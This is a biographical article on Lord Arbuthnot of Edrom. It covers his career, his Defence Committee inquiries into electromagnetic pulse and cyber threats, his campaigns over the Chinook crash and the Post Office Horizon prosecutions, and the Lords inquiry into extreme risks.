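# James Arbuthnot, Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom: career, the Lords risk committee and his public views on extreme risk

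## Career: barrister, MP, defence minister, committee chair and peer

James Arbuthnot, Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom (born 4 August 1952), is a British Conservative politician and former barrister. He was an MP from 1987 to 2015 and has sat in the House of Lords since 2015. He was Minister for Defence Procurement from 1995 to 1997, and from 2005 to 2014 he chaired the Defence Committee, the group of MPs that scrutinises the Ministry of Defence (MoD). In 2020 and 2021 he chaired a Lords inquiry into how the United Kingdom assesses and plans for extreme risks, meaning high-impact events that would do widespread damage to society and compromise the government's strategic objectives. The inquiry, which took evidence on artificial intelligence, is the main reason he is mentioned in public debate about catastrophe. He is better known in Britain as a parliamentary ally of the sub-postmasters whom the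 Post Office wrongly prosecuted.

His interest in extreme risk predates the Lords inquiry. It is on public record from his years at the Defence Committee, especially in two inquiries into threats to the electronic systems the country depends on.

### From the Bar to the front bench

Arbuthnot's father, Sir John Arbuthnot, was Conservative MP for Dover from 1950 to 1964. James Arbuthnot read law at Trinity College, Cambridge, graduated in 1974 and joined the Bar at Lincoln's Inn in 1975. He practised as a barrister, an English lawyer who specialises in arguing cases in court, and was also a councillor in the Royal Borough of Kensington and Chelsea from 1978 to 1987.

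He first stood for Parliament as the Conservative candidate in Cynon Valley, a safe Labour seat in industrial South Wales. He lost there at the general election of June 1983 and again in May 1984, at the by-election that followed the sitting member's death. In 1987 he stood in Wanstead and Woodford, a much more winnable seat on the north-eastern edge of London, and won with a majority of 16,412. When boundary changes abolished that seat in 1997, he moved to the new constituency of North East Hampshire, which he held until he left the Commons in March 2015.

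From 1988 he was parliamentary private secretary to Archie Hamilton at the MoD, and from 1990 to Peter Lilley, the trade and industry secretary. A parliamentary private secretary is an unpaid aide who keeps a minister in touch with backbench MPs. UK Parliament's *Parliamentary career* lists his first government post as assistant whip, from April 1992. Whips tell their party's MPs how the leadership wants them to vote, estimate how many will comply and report discontent to the leadership. In July 1994 he became a junior minister at the Department of Social Security, which ran pensions and benefits.

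Arbuthnot became minister for defence procurement on 6 July 1995 and kept the job until John Major's government fell on 1 May 1997. The minister answers to Parliament for the equipment the armed forces buy, its cost and any delays in delivery. Parallel Parliament's *Defence Acquisition Reform*, a transcript reprinted from Hansard, the official record of debates, shows him still taking part in Lords exchanges on the subject almost three decades later. His time at the Ministry of Defence also connected him to the dispute over the loss of an RAF Chinook helicopter in 1994, in which he came to contest the official finding.

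In opposition, William Hague made him Chief Whip, running the party's whipping operation in the Commons from June 1997 to June 2001 with a seat in the Shadow Cabinet. From July 2001 to January 2006 he sat on the Intelligence and Security Committee, a small group of MPs and peers who use secret material to oversee the intelligence agencies. Michael Howard brought him back to the front bench in November 2003 as shadow trade and industry secretary, the opposition's lead spokesman on business. He left that post after the 2005 election and became chair of the Defence Committee two months later.

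### Chair of the Defence Committee, 2005–2014

Arbuthnot chaired the Defence Committee, a House of Commons select committee, from 11 July 2005 to 28 April 2014. Select committees are groups of MPs or peers whom Parliament appoints to examine a subject or a department. They take evidence and publish recommendations, which the government must answer but need not accept. In 2010 the Commons began to elect most committee chairs by a ballot of all MPs, and it re-elected Arbuthnot on 9 June, as UK Parliament's *Defence Committee nominated* (2010) records. Under him the committee reported on the wars in Afghanistan and Libya, the 2010 defence review and the treatment of wounded service personnel.

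A committee chair can influence its findings, though not dictate them, through the choice of subject and witnesses and through the draft report put to members. The formal minutes in *Developing Threats* (2012), the House of Commons Defence Committee's report on electromagnetic pulse, let readers follow one inquiry from start to finish. The committee announced its terms of reference on 13 September 2011 and gave organisations a month to send written evidence. It held a single hearing, on 9 November, with nine witnesses. Arbuthnot opened it by asking for crisp answers and told the witnesses that the subject mattered more than the time available would suggest. On 8 February 2012 he brought a draft to the committee, and the nine members present agreed all 97 paragraphs. The committee published the report two weeks later.

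The committee's party balance affects how much weight its report can be given. Five of the twelve members were Conservatives, five were Labour, one was a Liberal Democrat and one was a Democratic Unionist, so Arbuthnot needed support from other parties to get a report agreed. The report also criticised a government led by his own party.

### Electromagnetic pulse

An electromagnetic pulse (EMP) is a burst of electromagnetic energy strong enough to disrupt or destroy electronic equipment. The committee treated the sun as the most likely source of comparable damage. When the sun throws out a large mass of plasma, the Earth's magnetic field fluctuates and drives currents through long conductors such as power lines. Those currents can wreck transformers, which are expensive, made to order and slow to replace. In the largest solar storm on record, the Carrington event of 1859, telegraph operators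 received shocks and papers caught fire. A much smaller storm in March 1989 brought down Quebec's grid within 90 seconds and left about six million people without power for nine hours.

A nuclear weapon that exploded between 25 and 500 miles up would have a similar effect, but faster and stronger. Its pulse has three parts. The first arrives within billionths of a second and damages microelectronics and control systems. The second resembles lightning. Most infrastructure is protected against lightning, but the first part may already have disabled that protection. The third is slower and pushes currents through transmission lines, much as a solar storm does. In 1962 an American test 250 miles above the Pacific knocked out streetlights in Hawaii, about 900 miles away. The committee also heard about small non-nuclear devices, with ranges from a few metres to a few kilometres, that private individuals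 could build.

Ministers told the committee that a severe solar event within five years had a moderate to high likelihood, and that a nuclear pulse attack was unlikely but would have very severe effects. Witnesses disagreed about how badly the British grid would suffer. Chris Train of National Grid argued that Britain's closely meshed network would not collapse in a cascade as an American one might. Avi Schnurr, who ran an international campaign and a series of summits on the subject, thought that too optimistic. National Grid put the chance that an extreme storm would disconnect at least one area at 62% for England and Wales and 91% for Great Britain, and estimated that replacing a transformer would take two months or more. Those percentages are for local loss, not a national blackout. Train and Schnurr agreed that the modelling was incomplete. Arbuthnot had already attended Schnurr's summit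 in Washington in April 2011, five months before the inquiry opened.

The sharpest passages are about who would be in charge. The MoD had told the committee that its Chief Scientific Adviser had no responsibility for the subject. At the hearing it emerged that he would have been a suitable witness, and the armed forces minister, Nick Harvey, apologised. John Tesh of the Cabinet Office explained that the department whose sector suffered most would ordinarily lead in a crisis. Members suggested that the arrangements looked chaotic, but Charles Hendry, the energy minister, called them "one of the most seamless examples of Government working". The committee wrote in its report that waiting to see where the damage fell was "not good enough".

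It recommended that the government name a lead department for space weather. It said the MoD should make clear who in the ministry was responsible for EMP, war-game its role in the aftermath and share what it knew with the companies that run civil infrastructure. It also called for independent checks on the modelling of the grid. It rejected the government's practice of planning for the consequences of an emergency "no matter what the cause", because general plans for blackouts would not cope with an event that might hit many countries at once and leave none of them free to help.

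The committee was less consistent about protecting the grid. It called for work on hardening infrastructure to begin urgently. About twenty paragraphs later, it asked the government and National Grid to find out whether hardening existing equipment was appropriate at all, because Train had warned that a protected transformer might simply pass the problem to the next one. The second position fits the evidence better. The committee had good evidence that responsibility was muddled, but less to support its views on engineering.

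The committee accepted that the risk of a nuclear pulse attack "may at present be low". News Sniffer, an archive of online news, has a story that quotes Arbuthnot calling an attack "quite likely". If the quotation is accurate, he rated the risk much higher than he and his colleagues had in their agreed text.

The MoD replied on 30 April 2012, after consulting the Cabinet Office and the energy department. According to Silicon UK's *UK Government Details Solar Storm Preparations*, the government declined to name one department to handle severe space weather and said the Prime Minister would choose a leader when an event occurred. On weapons, it preferred "preventing the causes of EMP, and not EMP itself". It also cited work under way with the energy industry, including new design requirements for some transformers.

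Two weeks later the Defence Secretary gave the official case at greater length in *3rd annual Electrical Infrastructure Security Summit* (Hammond, 2012). He credited Arbuthnot with "opening my eyes" to the weakness of electrical networks, but explained why he would not spend as the committee wished. He argued that a nuclear pulse attack needs both a warhead and a missile, that only a few states had both, and that none of them appeared to intend such an attack. Britain would treat one as a nuclear strike and respond accordingly. A terrorist group would find a dirty bomb easier. He said extra money would do more good against cyber attack, which was more likely because it was cheaper and deniable. He conceded a good deal on solar storms. He expected some disruption, reported that reserves of transformers were growing, and said the MoD would explore whether it could share more of its protective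 standards with civilian companies.

Hammond and the committee largely agreed about solar storms but disagreed sharply about nuclear weapons. Hammond ranked threats by likelihood, which is hard to fault when money is short. The committee focused on the scale of the harm and argued that a country should prepare for an event it might not recover from quickly, even if that event was unlikely. Neither argument refutes the other. However, Hammond did not answer the complaint about leadership, a problem that would have cost almost nothing to fix.

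When someone asked in June 2018 how the government was preparing for an EMP, the Ministry of Defence (2018) referred them to the committee's report from six years earlier, describing it as "still relevant and extant". That report had called the ministry's posture "somewhat complacent". The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has since become responsible for coordinating the space weather risk, according to the National Audit Office's *The UK's resilience to severe space weather*. But the National Audit Office found that the centre of government did not fully know how different sectors would respond to a severe event, or whether they would use specific or general plans.

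### Cyber-security

The committee opened its second inquiry into developing threats, on what a cyber attack could do to the armed forces, in January 2012, before it had finished the first. Members heard that an attack could stop whole combat units, such as aircraft and warships, from functioning, as BBC News reported in *UK 'complacent' over military cyber-attack risk, MPs warn*. In its report of 9 January 2013, the committee concluded that a sustained attack could "fatally" compromise the forces' ability to operate, because they depended so heavily on information technology and no defence against a changing threat would be complete.

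The committee therefore asked the government to set out its contingency plans for such an attack. "If it has none, it should say so – and urgently create some," Arbuthnot said in UK Parliament's *MPs publish report on Defence and Cyber Security* (2013). The committee also wanted more attention from ministers. It praised the military centre that defends the MoD's networks and supported spending on cyber capabilities for the forces, including a possible offensive one.

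Some specialists thought the committee's general verdict too harsh. Ian Brown, writing for the Oxford Internet Institute, pointed out that the government had found £650 million of new money for cyber-security at a time of deep cuts. He objected that the committee had not clearly separated the risk to defence systems from the risk to the nation at large, and he doubted that likely adversaries yet had both the motive and the means to cause serious physical damage. His criticisms concerned the committee's broad charge that the government lacked vigour, not the narrower question of what the forces would do if their systems failed.

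The government replied on 22 March 2013. It agreed that it had to keep pace with the threat and said that no single department could deal with it alone. But it refused to give details of any contingency plans, as Research Professional News reported in *Government acknowledges complexity of cybersecurity but won't reveal detailed plan* (2013). Publishing such plans would also help an attacker, but the refusal left MPs unable to tell whether any existed. The committee wrote back to the Defence Secretary on several points.

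Arbuthnot raised cyber-security in the Commons on 4 March 2014. In the transcript, Parallel Parliament's *Defence and Cyber-security Debate* (2014), he argues that when everybody is responsible for dealing with a threat, it can easily happen that nobody takes responsibility, and says, "Someone has to be in charge." He also doubted whether deterrence, the idea that fear of retaliation prevents attack, works in cyber-security, where a victim may not quickly learn who attacked, or even that an attack has happened.

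Mark Francois, the armed forces minister, replied more fully than his department had on EMP. In Parallel Parliament's record of the same debate, he said the head of the armed forces had made the four-star commander of Joint Forces Command the authority on cyber defence, with the Chief of Defence Intelligence in day-to-day control. He said the government would spend £860 million on cyber-security between 2011 and 2016, and the MoD had added £70 million of its own over four years. A new reserve of civilian specialists had recruited its first members. He disagreed with Arbuthnot on deterrence. He accepted that attackers can be hard to identify at first, but believed that an ability to strike back could still discourage them.

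The committee got much of what it wanted on the question of command, and Arbuthnot acknowledged this, saying the government was "at the very least, joining in the game". The committee got less on contingency plans. Francois spoke of keeping networks running and of exercises that included cyber scenarios, but did not describe how the forces would operate without those networks.

When another MP warned in that debate against putting all the nation's eggs in one basket, Arbuthnot said in an aside that he had discovered a new centre at Cambridge for the study of existential risk, the risk of events that would destroy humanity's long-term future. He told the House that it was "right up my street", since he was "a gloomy sort of person", and that he was already in close contact with it.

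### Peerage and outside posts

During the 2009 expenses scandal, Arbuthnot apologised for claiming public money to clean his swimming pool and repaid the money. Later that year, newspapers criticised a further £15,000 he had claimed for the upkeep of his second home, including tree surgery and painting a summer house.

He announced in June 2011 that he would not stand at the next election. In August 2015 the government named him in the list of peerages that follows the dissolution of a Parliament. He became a life peer, as Baron Arbuthnot of Edrom, on 1 October and took his place on the Conservative benches later that month. A life peer sits in the House of Lords without election and cannot pass the title on.

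He first sat on committees there dealing with European Union business, covering energy and environment from July 2019 and then security and justice from April 2020 to March 2021. From 15 October 2020 to 24 November 2021 he chaired the Select Committee on Risk Assessment and Risk Planning (the risk committee). He has also returned to the Joint Committee on the National Security Strategy, made up of MPs and peers, on which he had sat from 2010 to 2014. He was a member in June 2026, when it published the government's latest reply to it, part of a long-running dispute over who is in charge. In March the committee had complained that nobody outside government could tell which department was responsible for which part of security policy, and had asked for a named minister against each commitment. The government replied that it had assigned lead departments internally.

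His longest-running theme outside Parliament has been infrastructure and defence. He chairs the advisory panel of Thales UK, the British arm of a multinational defence and security manufacturer. He declared that post and his membership of the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, which deals with redress for sub-postmasters, in the Lords during the passage of the Data (Use and Access) Bill, as Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* records. The Horizon seat is unpaid. The Thales post is relevant when he argues for more spending on defence and security, although his concern with the subject was on record well before he entered the Lords.

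He is a senior associate fellow of the Royal United Services Institute, a defence and security think tank in London, and has served as a commissioner of the National Preparedness Commission, which promotes readiness for major crises. While an MP, he was parliamentary chairman of the Conservative Friends of Israel. He also belonged to a cross-party group, set up in October 2009, that worked for multilateral nuclear disarmament.

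## Two official findings he contested: the Chinook crash and the Post Office prosecutions

In both official findings that Arbuthnot contested, the authorities blamed people when a machine might have been at fault. The RAF blamed two dead pilots for a helicopter crash. The Post Office blamed sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run many of its branches, for money missing from accounts kept on its computer system, Horizon.

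### The Chinook crash

On 2 June 1994 an RAF Chinook helicopter flying from Northern Ireland towards Inverness hit a hillside on the Mull of Kintyre, a headland in western Scotland. All 29 people on board died, including 25 passengers who worked in security and intelligence in Northern Ireland. An RAF board of inquiry could not establish a definite cause. It thought the pilots had most probably chosen a rate of climb too low to clear the high ground, but it did not find them negligent. Two senior officers then reviewed the board's report. Air Vice Marshal Sir John Day concluded that the pilots, Flight Lieutenants Jonathan Tapper and Richard Cook, had been "negligent to a gross degree", and Air Chief Marshal Sir William Wratten agreed.

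*The Mull of Kintyre Review* (Philip, Forsyth and colleagues, 2011) set out in detail the serious case against the pilots. Data from the navigation computer indicated that the helicopter was flying at about 150 knots, in a gentle climb, a few seconds before it hit the hill. At that speed, RAF rules for flying by sight required 5.5 kilometres of visibility, but witnesses on the headland could see only 400 to 500 metres. A crew that lost sight of the ground was supposed to turn away from the hill and climb as fast as possible. Investigators found that both engines had been running normally. Day argued that the pilots could have slowed down, turned away or climbed to a safe height, but had not done so in time.

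Doubts about the finding centred partly on the software that controlled the engines. In 1993 the military aircraft testing establishment would not support releasing this version of the Chinook for service, partly because it could not verify that software. The ministry released the aircraft with restrictions. The trade magazine Computer Weekly told the Public Accounts Committee, the MPs who examine government spending, that it knew of no other safety-critical software with such a dense history of significant problems. It listed engine surges, run-downs and false cockpit warnings. The board of inquiry had looked into these problems but had no positive evidence that any had occurred on this flight.

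RAF regulations allowed a finding of negligence against dead aircrew only where there was "absolutely no doubt whatsoever". This standard was higher than a criminal court's because the dead cannot defend themselves. The pilots' supporters therefore had to show only that doubt remained, not that the software had failed. The helicopter carried no voice or data recorder, fire had damaged most of the wreckage, and the chief technical investigator could not confirm that the aircraft had been in working order.

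Malcolm Rifkind, the defence secretary, announced the RAF board's conclusions on 15 June 1995, three weeks before Arbuthnot joined the Ministry of Defence as procurement minister. The ministry defended the finding while he served there and for years afterwards. In *First Witness Statement of James Arbuthnot* (2024), he describes campaigning with others to clear the pilots. Hansard's *Mull of Kintyre Review* (2011) confirms his part in the campaign. Liam Fox, the defence secretary who ordered a fresh review, listed both Arbuthnot and Rifkind, who had come to think the finding unjust, among the MPs who had shown "unflagging interest in the case".

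Lord Philip, a retired Scottish judge, carried out the review with three politicians from different parties. The panel unanimously concluded that Day and Wratten had misapplied the standard of proof. The two reviewing officers had been certain themselves, but the test was whether anyone could reasonably or even speculatively doubt the finding, and the board of inquiry plainly did. Day and Wratten had also, in effect, presumed negligence where evidence was missing. The panel found that officials had not told Rifkind in 1995 that the board and the reviewing officers disagreed. On 13 July 2011 Fox announced that the ministry had set the finding aside, and he apologised to the families.

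Arbuthnot told the Commons that day that the two officers had been "quite wrong" but were "wholly honourable men" who had relied on legal advice. Jim Hood, a Labour MP who had investigated the crash on a select committee, said the officers had had no evidence for their decision. The review partly supports both views. The advice was unclear and inaccurate, but Day had also disregarded the technical investigator's caution and substituted his own judgement.

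The review cleared the pilots of negligence without explaining the crash, and relatives of the dead have kept asking for a public inquiry. In June 2025 a minister said that the Chinook Justice Campaign had sent the government a formal letter of the kind sent before a lawsuit (Ministry of Defence, *Chinook Helicopters*, 2025). MPs debated the crash again that November (proceedings reproduced by Westminster Brief).

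### How a shortfall became a crime

Computer Weekly had helped keep attention on the Chinook case, and Arbuthnot thanked one of its journalists by name in 2011. The magazine was also one reason he took the sub-postmasters seriously.

The Post Office introduced Horizon, built by the technology company Fujitsu, around the turn of the century. Sub-postmasters had to make their accounts balance before they could trade the next day. If Horizon showed that a branch should have held more money than it did, the Post Office demanded the difference from the sub-postmaster. A sub-postmaster who could neither explain nor pay the shortfall could report it and risk losing the branch, or sign accounts stating that the money was there. Signing was false accounting, a criminal offence. The Post Office, which claimed to have lost the money, investigated these cases, decided whom to charge and brought the prosecutions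 itself.

Jo Hamilton ran the Post Office branch in South Warnborough, a village in Arbuthnot's constituency. City AM's *'Not me, guv'* reports that the Post Office falsely accused her of stealing £36,000. In a 2015 letter to the business secretary, quoted in his statement, Arbuthnot wrote that the Post Office had charged her with theft although its own file contained no evidence of it. She pleaded guilty to false accounting after being told, falsely, that nobody else was having similar difficulties.

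### The Post Office's case, and why he doubted it

The Post Office had reasons for confidence. Tens of thousands of people used Horizon, most of them without trouble. The National Federation of SubPostmasters, which represented the people who ran the branches, supported the Post Office's view that the system worked. Courts had convicted the defendants, many of whom had pleaded guilty. Branches also held large amounts of cash, which could tempt people to steal. Arbuthnot's figures show that prosecutions rose from 10 in 1997, before Horizon, to 80 in 2001, after it was introduced. One might expect a better accounting system to catch thieves the old one had missed.

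But several of these arguments depended on Horizon's figures. A court ruling based on those figures was not independent evidence that they were right, and neither was a guilty plea from someone who had no way to check them.

Arbuthnot first heard of Hamilton's case from a local councillor in April 2009 and seems to have done little about it. In October David Bristow, the former sub-postmaster of Odiham, told Arbuthnot that the Post Office had removed him and wanted more than £42,000. Arbuthnot met Hamilton and Bristow that December and thought them truthful. He still believed that Hamilton had probably committed false accounting, though perhaps without any real choice, and he has since come to doubt even that. A senior figure in the federation, whom he respected, had told him that Horizon worked and that the sub-postmasters had caused their own problems. An article in Computer Weekly made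 him less inclined to accept this.

He then made no progress for two years. Pat McFadden, the minister responsible, replied that the Post Office was run at arm's length from the government and that these were operational matters for the company. Such an arrangement can be defended because ministers are poorly placed to run a business, but Arbuthnot came to think that it had left the public with no redress against a company whose only shareholder refused to oversee it.

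In December 2011 the Post Office also removed Bristow's successor at Odiham and closed the branch. Arbuthnot did not believe this was a coincidence. He knew of 34 similar cases by then, and within three months solicitors had heard from almost a hundred people. He also thought it significant that the allegations had multiplied soon after the Post Office installed a new computer system.

A sudden rise in cases could mean that the system was faulty or that it was catching thieves, and an MP's impression that his constituents are honest is weak evidence. Two unexplained shortfalls in succession at one branch are harder to dismiss. Together, Arbuthnot's reasons justified an investigation, which was all he was asking for at this stage.

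### The investigators and the mediation scheme

Arbuthnot gave the fullest account of what followed. He reconstructed it about ten years later from diaries, letters and emails, and accepts the Post Office's notes of several important meetings as accurate.

He first raised Horizon with the Post Office's incoming chair at a conference in October 2011. His original statement suggested September, which would have contradicted her evidence that she had not heard of Horizon before 27 September. After a journalist pointed this out, Arbuthnot corrected the date and apologised in *Second Witness Statement of James Arbuthnot* (2025).

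On 17 May 2012 he and another Conservative MP, Oliver Letwin, met the Post Office's chair and chief executive. The Post Office offered to pay for forensic accountants to examine the complaints. This dealt with the two obstacles that had worried the sub-postmasters' solicitors, access to Horizon and the cost. The Post Office proposed a small firm called Second Sight. Because the Post Office was also paying the firm, MPs interviewed Second Sight before agreeing. Arbuthnot also sought the approval of Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster who had founded the Justice for Subpostmasters Alliance. The Post Office set aside £5,000 for Bates's own accountant to check Second Sight's early work.

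Arbuthnot trusted the Post Office at this point. In March 2013 he wrote to its chair expressing "gratitude and admiration" for the Post Office's handling of the matter, and mentioned that Second Sight had heard questions about Horizon's integrity. The chair objected, fairly, that the investigators were passing on opinions before the Post Office could reply. She also told him that there was a limit to how much the Post Office would spend on the investigation.

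Second Sight published its interim report on 8 July 2013. It found that Horizon worked as intended almost all the time, but that two software defects had caused errors in the accounts of 76 branches. Arbuthnot drafted a parliamentary question saying that the software itself did not seem to be at fault, and now concedes that this was "not completely accurate". Jo Swinson, the minister, told MPs on 9 July that there was no evidence that better procedures would have changed any conviction.

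A week after the interim report, a barrister gave the Post Office written advice about the reliability of technical evidence it had used in prosecutions. The Post Office did not tell the MPs. Arbuthnot learned of the advice in November 2020, when the Court of Appeal discussed it.

The Post Office set up a mediation scheme in August 2013, and about 150 people applied. Second Sight investigated each application and recommended whether it should go to mediation. A working group then discussed the recommendation. The Post Office and Bates's alliance had one vote each, and the chairman, the retired judge Sir Anthony Hooper, decided if they disagreed. Second Sight did not submit its first case review until May 2014, and Arbuthnot was still advising other MPs to be patient that September.

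By then the Post Office was arguing that some applicants should be refused mediation because they had pleaded guilty. At a meeting on 17 November, its representatives proposed excluding everyone who had done so. Arbuthnot asked why they thought he would ever have supported a scheme that excluded Hamilton, his own constituent. By his account, they had no answer. He calculated that the Post Office was now objecting to about 90% of cases.

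The Post Office replied that it had followed the procedure everyone had agreed, spent a great deal of time and money, looked into more than 90 cases and found no evidence of a problem with Horizon. It also said that mediation could not overturn a conviction. Arbuthnot accepted this, but he had understood the scheme as a way to find out whether the evidence behind the convictions was sound. If it was not, the cases could go to the appeal courts. The Post Office's position meant that nobody would examine the evidence in the cases where a mistake had done the most harm.

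As a compromise, the MPs suggested that a case should normally go to mediation if Second Sight recommended it. The Post Office's board refused. On 8 December 2014 Arbuthnot told the chief executive that he had lost faith in the board's commitment to a fair outcome, and released the correspondence to the press. He handed leadership of a group of more than 140 MPs to the Labour MP Kevan Jones, partly because he was about to leave the Commons.

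In March 2015 the Post Office dismissed Second Sight and closed the working group, saying no case had shown Horizon to be at fault. The next day Arbuthnot asked the Prime Minister to make sure the investigators' final report was not suppressed. He also sent Hamilton's case to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can refer suspected miscarriages of justice to an appeal court.

He told the public inquiry in 2024 that the Post Office had been "stringing MPs along" to protect Horizon and perhaps its own existence, as Hargreaves Lansdown's *Post Office inquiry* reports. The motive is his inference. The company had held the barrister's advice for 16 months when its board rejected the MPs' compromise, but the dates don't show which directors and managers knew of the advice.

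### The litigation

Bates and more than 500 other sub-postmasters sued the Post Office in the High Court. In January 2017 Arbuthnot heard that the company had accepted, after previously denying it, that others could gain remote access to branch accounts without the sub-postmaster's knowledge. If someone else could alter the accounts, a shortfall alone could not prove that the sub-postmaster had taken the money. Arbuthnot thought the admission was central to the case and that the Post Office should have settled at once.

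In March 2019, Mr Justice Fraser ruled for the claimants in a trial about their contracts. The Post Office then asked him to step down, alleging bias. He refused, and the Court of Appeal rejected the Post Office's challenge. The two sides settled on 11 December 2019. Five days later, Fraser ruled that defects in the Horizon software had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions, including Hamilton's.

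Hansard's *Post Office* (2020) records Arbuthnot asking in the Lords in June 2020 what the government had done to set up the independent inquiry that the Prime Minister had promised in February. The minister answered that the government had announced a review the week before. Arbuthnot kept pressing for a properly independent inquiry, and in 2021 the government gave the inquiry legal powers to compel evidence.

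### The presumption that computers are reliable

The law made Horizon's figures hard to challenge, because courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. A 1984 statute had required anyone relying on a computer record in a criminal trial to show that the computer had been operating properly. Parliament repealed that rule in 1999, and the courts returned to the older presumption.

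A practical argument for the presumption is that criminal trials are full of phone records, emails and bank statements, and would take far longer if the prosecution had to prove that every machine involved was working properly. But the presumption is much less fair when the defendant cannot get the evidence needed to rebut it. A sub-postmaster saw a figure on a screen, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of known errors.

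Arbuthnot listed questions that he thought the Post Office's directors should have asked. The first was how likely it was that a new computer system would be free enough of error to base prosecutions on. Another was whether the contractor should have been able to charge for disclosing faults. He regards teething problems as inevitable in a new system, so he would expect the organisation using it to look for errors before accusing anyone.

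In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice opened a call for evidence on changing the presumption. It proposed to exclude routine material such as text messages and photographs from any reform, which would answer much of the practical objection.

### Redress

The 2019 settlement left the claimants with little, because most of the money went to their lawyers and the investors who had funded the case. Sub-postmasters who had not sued could apply for compensation on better terms. Arbuthnot called the government's refusal to do more for the claimants shameful. In late 2021 he helped persuade the Commons business committee to hold hearings on compensation. The committee reported in February 2022, and the government reopened the settlement soon afterwards.

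In September 2023 the government offered £600,000 to anyone whose Horizon conviction a court had overturned. People who turned it down could still have their losses assessed individually. Arbuthnot defended the offer on BBC radio as "a choice" and said it would help some people put the matter behind them.

Critics called the offer "take it or leave it". The sum was generous for people with modest losses and spared them a long argument over documents, but it might be too little for someone who had lost a business, a house and 20 years of earnings. People who were old, ill or in debt could not easily wait for more. Arbuthnot was right that claimants had a choice, but how freely they could make it depended on how quickly the government dealt with individual claims.

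In December 2023 the Horizon Compensation Advisory Board, on which he sits, recommended that the government overturn all the Post Office's convictions from the Horizon period. This would mean Parliament setting aside court verdicts and probably clearing some people who had stolen money, but the board thought that preferable to leaving hundreds of innocent people to appeal one by one. After an ITV drama brought the scandal to a much larger public in January 2024, ministers agreed. An act passed that May quashed the convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, and Scotland passed its own act.

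By June 2025 the government had paid more than £1 billion in redress. Arbuthnot had warned the year before that the schemes still left out sub-postmasters' families and some employees who had suffered. In July 2025 Sir Wyn Williams, the retired judge who chaired the public inquiry, recommended that the government compensate close family members too.

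## The Lords risk committee: his case against the government's system, and the reply

When the Court of Appeal quashed Jo Hamilton's conviction in April 2021, Arbuthnot was six months into an inquiry about the British government's method for ranking the dangers facing the country, another official system that its owners trusted.

Arbuthnot opened the House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks (RARPC Report) Debate* in January 2023. He recalled that the chaotic early response to Covid-19 had led Lord Rees, the Astronomer Royal, to suggest a special select committee on how the country assesses and plans for risks of all kinds. Arbuthnot's eleven colleagues on the risk committee included Lord Robertson, a former secretary general of NATO; Lord Browne, a former defence secretary; and Lord Mair, an engineer. Three of the twelve members, Rees, Browne and Lord Triesman, declared links with the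 Cambridge centre for existential risk that Arbuthnot had mentioned to the Commons in 2014.

According to its report, *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), the House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee received 99 written submissions and questioned 85 witnesses in 29 sessions. Those who gave evidence included former chief scientific advisers, generals, insurers, mountain rescuers, Swedish and Singaporean officials and three novelists. Artificial intelligence was one of several case studies. In June 2021 the government let members read the less secret of two classified versions of its National Security Risk Assessment (NSRA). They could not discuss the contents in their report but used them to check their conclusions.

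### How the government ranks risks

The NSRA covers threats, which involve malicious intent, and hazards, which do not. At the time of the inquiry, the Cabinet Office's Civil Contingencies Secretariat produced it every two years. The 2019 edition contained about 130 risks.

Each department identified risks in its own field and wrote a reasonable worst-case scenario for each, somewhere between the most likely outcome and the worst imaginable one. The scenario was a judgement for planning, not a forecast. Expert groups questioned it, and the department then scored it from one to five for likelihood and for impact. Each extra point meant a tenfold increase, so an event that scored four for likelihood was 100 times as likely as one that scored two. Likelihood meant the chance of the event happening within two years. Impact was an average across several kinds of harm, including harm to people,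 the economy, essential services and the environment.

The two scores determined each risk's place on a grid. Senior scientists and ministers approved the finished document, and each risk had a lead department responsible for planning for it. The government also published a shorter version, the National Risk Register, which listed 38 risks in 2020.

Roger Hargreaves, who ran the secretariat, told the committee that other governments regarded the British system as a gold standard. It let officials compare floods with terrorist attacks by a single method. Every risk had an owner, and even witnesses who criticised the results thought that principle sound. Hargreaves defended the two-year window by arguing that officials can say less about a risk the further ahead they look. Officials also based planning assumptions on the consequences that many emergencies share, which would help with events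 nobody had listed.

There were good reasons for some secrecy too. David Blagden, a security scholar at the University of Exeter, pointed out that nobody should publish a guide to hacking a nuclear power station. He also said that ministers who know the public will read a list tend to add risks or widen the categories, so that nobody can accuse them of missing something (House of Lords Risk Assessment and Risk Planning Committee, *Corrected oral evidence*, 2021). Blagden still wanted a public register, but his argument is awkward for the committee, which wanted the government's list to be both more open and shorter.

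Covid-19 exposed failures in both assessing risk and preparing for it. The government had ranked a pandemic among its most serious risks for a decade, but it had expected influenza, and in 2017 it projected up to 100 deaths from a new infectious disease. Arbuthnot put the actual toll at 211,000 by January 2023. Better risk scores would not have solved the failure to prepare. After Exercise Cygnus, a pandemic rehearsal in 2016, officials had recommended a plan setting out who would do what. The committee concluded that the government had not properly put this into effect when Covid arrived.

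### The solar storm

Arbuthnot's favourite example was a solar storm on the scale of the Carrington event of 1859, a danger the Defence Committee had examined in 2012. He said the government used to treat such a storm as a one-in-100-year event, then changed the estimate to one in 200 years when more than 100 years had passed without one. He called this "an odd approach to probability".

If a storm has the same chance p of happening each year, the chance of at least one storm in n years is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. This formula is an illustration of what was at stake, not the government's own calculation.

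| Yearly chance | Chance within two years | Chance within twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 2% | 18% |
| One in 200 | 1% | 9.5% |

Changing the estimate from one in 100 to one in 200 halves the two-year likelihood. On a scale where each point represents a factor of ten, that lowers the score by only 0.3 of a point, so the change Arbuthnot complained about would hardly have moved the storm on the government's grid.

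The length of the window matters much more. Looking twenty years ahead instead of two makes the storm about nine times as likely, which is worth almost a full point. A short window also makes rare events look less important beside routine ones. Over two years, a flood with an even chance of happening each year is about 38 times as likely as the one-in-100 storm. Over twenty years it is only five or six times as likely, because the flood is already almost certain.

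Arbuthnot was only partly right about the change itself. A century and a half without a storm is evidence, though weak, that such storms are rarer than people thought. On the same assumptions, the chance of seeing none between 1859 and 2012 is about 21% if the yearly chance is one in 100, and about 46% if it is one in 200.

His larger complaint was that officials weighed likelihood against impact and left out vulnerability, or how badly placed the country is to cope. If a storm brought down the electricity grid, the pumps that supply water would stop and mobile phone masts would lose power. Britain would probably have about 12 hours' warning but would learn how severe the storm was only 15 to 30 minutes before it arrived, leaving little time to improvise.

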